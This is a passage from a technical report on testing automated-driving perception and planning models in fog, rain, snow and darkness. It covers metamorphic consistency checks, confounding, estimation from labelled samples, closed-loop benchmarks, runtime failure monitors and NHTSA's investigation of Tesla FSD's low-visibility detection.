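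MET-POSE tested human pose estimation in film stills, without fog, rain or snow, so its failure rates don't apply to driving systems. Its lessons for driving tests are to compare methods using the same number of attempts, and to treat "found nothing in either image" as unresolved if the scene may contain a pedestrian.

### Did darkness cause the violations?

Pairing images of the same scene removes many differences between day and night, but those differences return when a tester compares violation rates from different sets of pairs. Suppose a detector's outputs disagree on 2% of nearby parked cars and 20% of distant ones, regardless of the light. If 80% of the cars in a set of day–day pairs are nearby, the violation rate is 5.6%. If the day–night pairs come from wider roads, where only 40% of the cars are nearby, the rate more than doubles to 12.8%, even though darkness has no effect.

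This is confounding, in which the tester attributes to darkness an effect caused by another difference between the two groups, such as traffic, location or clothing. In *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025) trained a detector on clear images and on bad-weather images generated from them. On the ACDC dataset, its average precision was 47.5% on real fog but only 32.0% on clear images. The clear images contained more small objects and more objects of difficult types, which probably explains much of the difference.

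*Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake, 2024), an earlier study, used simulation to separate such factors. The researchers first tested a pedestrian detector on artificially darkened photographs, where it generally did better on people with lighter skin. But this result depended on who else was in the picture. When they kept only photographs in which everyone had the same skin tone, the detector did better on people with darker skin by most measures.

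The next tests used the CARLA simulator, with one type of pedestrian and one level of fog in each run. Detection got worse as the fog thickened, and the detector missed children more often than adults. Skin tone and gender made little difference, perhaps because the simulated pedestrians' clothes left only their faces and hands bare. The detector missed children no more often than adults when they were close to the car, so a comparison that ignored distance would have been incomplete.

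The largest gap in recall (the share of pedestrians found) between body sizes narrowed from 9.5 percentage points without fog to 5.0 in the thickest fog. A smaller gap isn't necessarily an improvement, because the gap can also shrink when a detector misses more people in every group.

Pathiraja and colleagues could not put the same person in different clothes, so they could not test the effect of dark coats. Software that turns a daytime photograph into a night scene keeps everyone's clothes the same, which helps a tester find out whether darkness causes the detector's failures. But real pedestrians may dress differently on a winter night, and a tester who wants to know how often the detector fails at night should include those differences.

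Shapiro and colleagues have since controlled the scene more tightly by recording the positions of all vehicles and pedestrians in CARLA and replaying the same events in fog, in rain and at night. They used the pairs to train an image generator, but the method would suit a consistency test. Their night setting also had a fog density of 5 to 15, compared with at most 0.1 in clear weather. This is harmless for training the generator, but a tester would have to change one setting at a time to attribute violations to darkness.

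Recorded images don't allow this control, but the tester can group objects by size and distance and compare violation rates within each group. In the parked-car example, the rates within each group would be the same by day and at night. Grouping doesn't help with differences that nobody recorded.

### What a small labelled sample adds

A tester can estimate the number of false alarms by having people inspect a random sample of violations. Suppose the check on the 1,000 objects had also produced 30 false alarms, for a total of 150 violations. If people inspected 50 of the violations and confirmed 40, the tester would estimate that 80% of all 150, or 120, were real. In the study by Cho and colleagues, people confirmed 62% of 967 violations, close to the share that drivers confirmed for AutoMT.

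Inspecting violations never reveals a shared miss, which is an object the detector missed in both images of a pair. To find shared misses, people have to mark every object they can see in a random sample of all the pairs, including the ones that passed, without being shown the detector's boxes. If the detector missed 4 of 100 sampled objects in both images, the true rate of shared misses could plausibly be from 1% to 10%. With 16 shared misses among 400 objects, the range narrows to roughly 2% to 6%. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger because objects in the same image tend to be similar.

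The tester can also combine the labels with the much larger number of unlabelled pairs. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a method for this called prediction-powered inference. Applied to misses at night, it gives

estimate = λ · V_unlabelled + (M_labelled − λ · V_labelled)

where V is the violation rate, M is the share of objects missed at night, and λ sets how much weight the violations receive. Suppose 12% of the unlabelled pairs are violations, and each pair shows one object. In a labelled sample of 200 pairs, 13% are violations and the detector missed 16% of the objects at night. With λ = 1, the estimate is 12% + (16% − 13%) = 15%. For any fixed λ, the method gives the right answer on average even if violations are a poor guide to misses, as long as the labelled pairs are a random sample.

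Combining a labelled sample with consistency checks on unlabelled pairs saves labels only if violations and misses are strongly correlated. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) proved in *No Free Lunch* that a widely used version of this method does worse than labels alone when the correlation is too low for the sample size. In the example with 1,000 objects, the correlation between a violation and a miss at night is about 0.79, so with plenty of unlabelled pairs and the best λ, the tester would need less than 40% as many labels for the same precision. The correlation between a violation and a shared miss is only about −0.08, so the check saves almost no labels when estimating shared misses.

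Each weather or light condition needs its own labelled sample. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, set a detector's confidence threshold so that it would miss no more than 20% of objects on average. With a threshold based on clear days in BDD100K, the detector missed 28 to 36% of objects at night. Separate thresholds based on labelled night images brought the misses back within the limit but produced 43 to 117 false detections per image. A consistency check's false-alarm rate, if measured on pairs of sunny and rainy images, may be just as misleading for pairs of day and night images.

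Labels from other datasets are a weaker substitute. Yoo and colleagues added varying amounts of blur, noise and similar effects to labelled images, then fitted a formula that predicts a detector's accuracy from the agreement and confidence of its boxes. They could then apply the formula to a new dataset without labels. The prediction relies on the detector failing on the new images much as it did on the old ones, which is uncertain for images of a wet road at night.

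A tester who wants to find failures rather than estimate their rate can choose which cases to examine. For 44 classifiers, Wei and colleagues ranked images by how much confidence the classifier kept in the right answer after artificial changes such as blur. They then tested the classifiers on photographs of the same images displayed on a screen. With mild distortion, the fifth of images ranked riskiest contained 67% of the failures on average, compared with 58% when the ranking used confidence on the original images. They ranked only images that the classifier had originally got right, so this approach finds new failures but not errors shared by the original and changed images. The selected cases also fail more often than usual, so the tester still needs a random sample to estimate how often the detector fails.

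## What do these tests say about how a car will drive?

Most of the results described so far come from open-loop tests, which run the model on stored images, so its output has no effect on the next image. During a drive, if the car steers too far to the left, the next camera image shows the road from further left, and the model has to respond to that view. Engineers call tests that include this feedback closed-loop. Because open-loop tests lack this feedback, a violation they find may or may not correspond to dangerous driving.

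### How errors shrink or grow

A consistency check on single frames can give two detectors the same violation rate even if they would make a car drive differently. Suppose each detector misses a pedestrian in 10 of 100 frames, recorded over 10 seconds (the numbers are invented). The first misses every tenth frame. A tracker like Apollo's, which treats an obstacle as lost after three consecutive misses, would bridge every gap, and the car would drive as if the detector had missed nothing. The second misses ten frames in a row. The tracker would drop the pedestrian after the third miss, and a car at 50 km/h would travel another 11 m before the detector found the pedestrian again.

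Other parts of the car can also compensate for a detection error. Radar may detect a lorry that the camera misses in fog. Some errors may not affect the planned path, such as missing a car parked on the far side of the road. But the planner can make an error worse, for example by making the car brake hard for a nonexistent obstacle that the detector reports for half a second.

In end-to-end models, small steering errors can add up. At 54 km/h, a car pointing one degree away from its lane's direction drifts sideways by about a metre in four seconds. In an open-loop test the error stays at one degree, because every image comes from a car that someone kept in its lane. When the model steers the car, a good model corrects the drift as the view changes, but a poor one receives views unlike any in its training data and may leave the road.

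### Component failures and failed drives

Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, tested 32 kinds of image change on a perception component and on whole driving systems. They ran the component, a segmentation network called SegFormer, on computer-generated street images and scored its output against labels. For the driving tests, they used DAVE-2, an end-to-end network that controls steering and speed, on 10 roads in Udacity's simulator and in Donkey Car, which simulates a small radio-controlled car.

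They applied each change at five strengths, which makes 50 drives per change in each simulator. The strongest level was the last at which the researchers could still understand the scene. These are some of the results, averaged over the five strengths:

| Image change | Segmentation (intersection over union) | Drives completed, Udacity | Drives completed, Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
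| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Fog | 0.56 | 54% | 90% |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |
| Impulse noise (scattered bright and dark pixels) | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| False colours | 0.50 | 24% | 82% |

In Lambertenghi and colleagues' experiment, the component test did not usefully predict which changes would cause failed drives. Snow caused most of the drives in Udacity to fail although it hardly affected segmentation, while impulse noise badly damaged segmentation with little effect on the driving. The researchers don't report a correlation between segmentation accuracy and completed drives, but calculating it from their published figures gives about 0.09 in Udacity and −0.15 in Donkey Car, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. These correlations cover the 31 changes with results for both measures.

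DAVE-2 never used SegFormer's output, so this doesn't show that perception errors are harmless. The comparison also can't separate the difference between a component and a whole system from the difference between two networks trained on different images. Even the two driving tests agreed only weakly, with a correlation of about 0.30, although both used the same network design. A better experiment would feed the segmentation output to a planner and record both the segmentation errors and the resulting drive.

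The two levels agreed better on weather that the simulators produced themselves. SegFormer's score fell from 0.66 in normal conditions to 0.37 in fog and 0.39 in rain. On a harder set of roads in Udacity, the share of drives that DAVE-2 completed fell from 64% to 14% in fog and 42% in rain. Retraining each network on altered images improved its results in both fog and rain. However, two weather conditions are too few to establish a pattern.

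The driving tests also exposed a kind of failure that comparing steering angles on stored images could not have found. When the researchers increased the colour saturation in Donkey Car, the car never left the road, but 27 of the 50 drives failed, all because the car took longer than the 200 seconds allowed.

### Changing the appearance of a fixed scene

In *The Constant Eye*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of weather on planners from the effect of different roads by editing the same scenes. They took 2,304 scenes from NAVSIM, a benchmark built from real recordings, and used the image generator Flux to give each scene 10 new appearances. These include heavy rain, heavy snow, dusk and dust, as well as motion blur and the look of a toy-like simulator.

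NAVSIM is a compromise between a stored-image test and a drive. The planner receives one set of recorded images and outputs a path for the next four seconds. The benchmark then simulates the car following that path while other road users repeat their recorded movements. The planner gets no new images along the way. Wang and colleagues used a version of the NAVSIM score with this form:

score = (product of the penalty terms) × (weighted average of the other terms)

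The penalty terms cover collisions, leaving the drivable area, driving in the wrong direction and breaking traffic light rules. The other terms include progress, lane keeping and comfort. Because the penalties multiply the other terms, a high comfort score can't make up for a collision.

The team tested three planners, first with their usual image networks and then with DINOv3. This is a large vision network that learned from images without labels, and the team froze it, so that training for driving could not change it. These are the scores on the original scenes and on five appearances that the planners had not seen in training:

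| Planner | Usual network: original → altered | Drop | DINOv3: original → altered | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 84.5 → 76.0 | 10.1% | 85.7 → 84.8 | 1.0% |
| DiffusionDrive | 87.3 → 80.4 | 7.9% | 87.3 → 86.7 | 0.7% |
| GTRS-Dense | 87.9 → 82.9 | 5.8% | 87.8 → 87.2 | 0.7% |

Freezing the network seems to matter as much as the choice of network. In a separate test with a smaller version of DINOv3, the score fell by 2.2% with the network frozen and by 7.5% when the team let it adapt to the driving data. Training on other altered images also helped the three planners, but their scores still fell by 3.1% to 5.3%.

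Wang and colleagues describe the changes in geometry as negligible but don't report measuring them. However, if Flux had often moved a kerb or erased a lane, the planners with DINOv3 should have lost more than 1%. These planners' results suggest that the altered images still contained most of what a planner needs to score well.

A lower score doesn't always mean worse driving. One of GTRS-Dense's largest losses was in progress, which fell from 81.8 to 75.9, and in one altered scene the planner almost stopped. The score penalizes lost progress, but AutoMT's snow relation requires a car to slow down. LTF's losses were more clearly errors. It left the drivable area and caused collisions more often, and in one heavy-snow example its path ran into the kerb.

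### Driving from memory

A high NAVSIM score may say little about whether a planner notices other road users. Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, showed this by taking away a planner's view of the present. They modified a planner called DrivoR in three steps:

1. An image network converted camera views from earlier drives into compact codes. The team stored each code with the position and direction of the car.
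2. During the test, the planner received no current images. Instead, it retrieved up to 10 codes recorded within 20 m of its position, each from a different drive.
3. The planner combined these memories with the car's current speed, its acceleration and a navigation command such as "turn left", then chose a path.

The memories can show the road layout, a crossing or a place that is usually crowded. They can't show whether a pedestrian is on the crossing now. The team ran the modified planner on NAVSIM and on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in the CARLA simulator with 220 routes built around encounters with other traffic:

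| What the planner received | NAVSIM score | Bench2Drive routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Current camera images | 93.7 | 30.5% |
| Memories of earlier drives | 91.1 | 9.5% |
| Neither | 72.9 | 2.4% |

(All three versions also received the car's speed and the navigation command, and on NAVSIM its acceleration.)

On NAVSIM, the planner lost less than three points with no view of the current traffic. Löwens and colleagues attribute this partly to the starting speed and acceleration, which come from a human driver. If the driver had already begun to brake for a red light, the planner needed only a memory of the junction ahead to keep braking. The planner also drove cautiously, which avoids many collisions within four seconds.

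In Bench2Drive, each route starts with the car standing still, so the starting speed provides no information. The version with memories completed 21 of the 220 routes, about a third as many as the version with cameras, and its successful routes lasted 79 seconds on average. It completed all five routes in which another car merges onto a highway, because always slowing down before the merge was enough.

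Two smaller experiments suggest that traffic matters more than the length of the drive. In the simulator HUGSIM, where episodes lasted up to 56 seconds and routes were mostly straight and simple, the version with memories scored 32.2 and the version with cameras 36.4. In RealEngine, which rebuilds real scenes, the version with memories scored 72.3 and the version with cameras 88.2 in ordinary closed-loop driving. Those scores fell to 28.1 and 53.8 when the simulator inserted extra road users. RealEngine's ordinary test had only 14 scenes, so the exact figures are uncertain.

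The same problem affects metamorphic tests on repeated visits to one place. A planner that chooses nearly the same path at a junction on a sunny day and on a snowy one passes the test, whether it recognised the road and traffic both times or followed the road layout and ignored the traffic. This is a version of the shared errors in the previous section, except that here even the correct part of the answer may have come from the background.

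It also limits what the DINOv3 results show. Wang and colleagues used scenes from the same NAVSIM test set and a related score, so their planners could have kept most of their points in snow by recognising the road, even if they had become worse at noticing pedestrians.

A tester can reduce the problem by adding a relation that requires the output to change. For example, they could insert a pedestrian into the planned path in both the sunny and the snowy view, then check that the planner brakes each time. A planner that relies on the static scene would fail both checks.

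### Checking relations during a drive

Metamorphic relations can also serve as a warning system while a car is moving. Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues (2023), in *MARMOT*, describe an early monitor of this kind, MarMot, for models that keep a car in its lane. For each camera image, MarMot makes an altered copy, runs the driving model on both and compares the steering. It uses five relations. Four of them make the image darker, higher in contrast, noisier or blurrier, and the steering should stay about the same. The fifth flips the image left to right, so the steering should reverse. The score for the flip is

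u = |s + s′|

where s is the steering for the original image and s′ the steering for the flipped one. If the model steers 10 degrees left in the original and 7 degrees right in the copy, u is 3. MarMot combines the scores of the last 10 images to smooth out brief peaks, and raises an alarm when the result is more than 10% above the highest value from normal driving.

The team tested MarMot on a small rover that followed coloured tape at up to 0.4 metres per second, and on DAVE-2 in Udacity's simulator. They caused failures with image filters, simulated weather, physical disturbances such as a torch or an obstacle, and deliberately faulty driving networks. The flip was the best relation overall:

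| Result for the flip relation | Rover, circuit 1 | Rover, circuit 2 | Simulated car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected: filters or simulated weather | 35% | 65% | 54% |
| Failures detected: physical disturbances | 44% | 56% | Not tested |
| Failures detected: faulty networks | 100% | 100% | 43% |
| False alarms in normal driving | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| False alarms with harmless disturbances or faults | 22–53% | 8–44% | Not tested |

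In the simulator, the contrast relation did better on faulty networks, detecting 88% of those failures. The relations were therefore good at exposing a badly trained model but missed many failures caused by the surroundings. One reason is that outside disturbances left less time for detection. They usually drove the rover off the track within about seven seconds, while faulty networks often took 20 to 40 seconds to fail. Another reason is that the relation can hold while the model is wrong. If fog makes the model steer straight ahead whatever the image shows, then s and s′ are both 0 and MarMot detects nothing.

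The false-alarm rates are per recording, and on the rover's second circuit a recording lasted about 24 seconds, so a rate of 10% means a false alarm roughly every four minutes. The team ran the monitors on recorded drives, so no alarm stopped the rover. They also measured how the results changed if an alarm had to come some time before the rover left the track. When they required one or two seconds' notice, every monitor did much worse on failures caused by image filters. For faulty networks, MarMot's results hardly changed even with four seconds' notice.

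For comparison, the team tested a monitor that reacts to unfamiliar images rather than inconsistent steering. In simulated bad weather, its best version detected every failure but also raised false alarms in 17% of normal recordings. On the rover, the same version detected about 10% of the failures with outside causes and none of those from faulty networks. Since the two monitors rely on different signs of trouble, a car could reasonably use both.

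Newer monitors cover more of the driving system. Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026), in *EvoEye*, point out that a collision can result from how modules interact even when each module behaves normally. Their monitor, which is not metamorphic, reads the messages that Apollo's perception, prediction, planning and control modules send each other and uses a neural network to estimate the risk of a collision in the next few seconds.

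The team tested the monitors in highway and urban scenarios in CARLA, allowing each a false-alarm rate of 5%. EvoEye detected 37.8 percentage points more of the moments before a collision than the best earlier monitor in the highway scenarios, and 29.8 points more in the urban ones. Its median warning times were 4.2 and 2.8 seconds, which might be enough for the car to brake. But if the 5% applies to individual frames, a monitor that checks 10 frames per second would give an average of 30 false warnings a minute. These would probably cluster, but a driver would still get far too many.

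### Tesla's visibility detector

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) shows how condition detection can fail on real roads. FSD is a driver assistance system that relies on cameras alone and requires constant driver supervision. Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021 and introduced software meant to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver. If that software fails in fog, there is no radar to detect the car ahead.

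The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into Tesla's FSD in low visibility in October 2024, after four reported crashes. It upgraded the case to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that the fatal crash killed a pedestrian and that an engineering analysis is often the last step before a recall.

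In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the regulator revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of those FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The condition detector and the perception system therefore failed together. This is also the most harmful case when a tester uses a condition detector to choose image pairs, but the consequences are worse in a car, because the driver gets no warning when the car stops detecting what is in front of it.

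Tesla started work on an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. In April 2025, Tesla said publicly that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. By March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the detector update or which cars had it.

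The latest document found is NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July with a reply due by 12 August. It asks for much of what a tester would want to know about any condition detector:

- how often two versions of the detector were right and wrong, including both false alarms and missed conditions
- how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility after it first comes into view, and how long it then takes to alert the driver
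- whether changes meant to reduce unnecessary braking made the detector miss more real hazards

Another question in the letter is why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. Even a correct detection is of little use if the driver doesn't notice the alert. A further question is whether Tesla's public statement that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" is accurate.

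The letter refers to an "alleged defect", so NHTSA had not yet reached a final conclusion. The nine crashes also don't give a failure rate, because nobody has published how far these cars drove in poor visibility or how often the detector worked.

NHTSA examined crashes, whereas a metamorphic test compares outputs on related inputs. Such a test could reveal the same weakness before a crash. A tester could take a clear video in which FSD follows another car, add gradually thickening fog, and check that the visibility alert comes several seconds before the perception system loses the car ahead. If the system loses the car first, the visibility detector is too late, however accurate it may be on single images.
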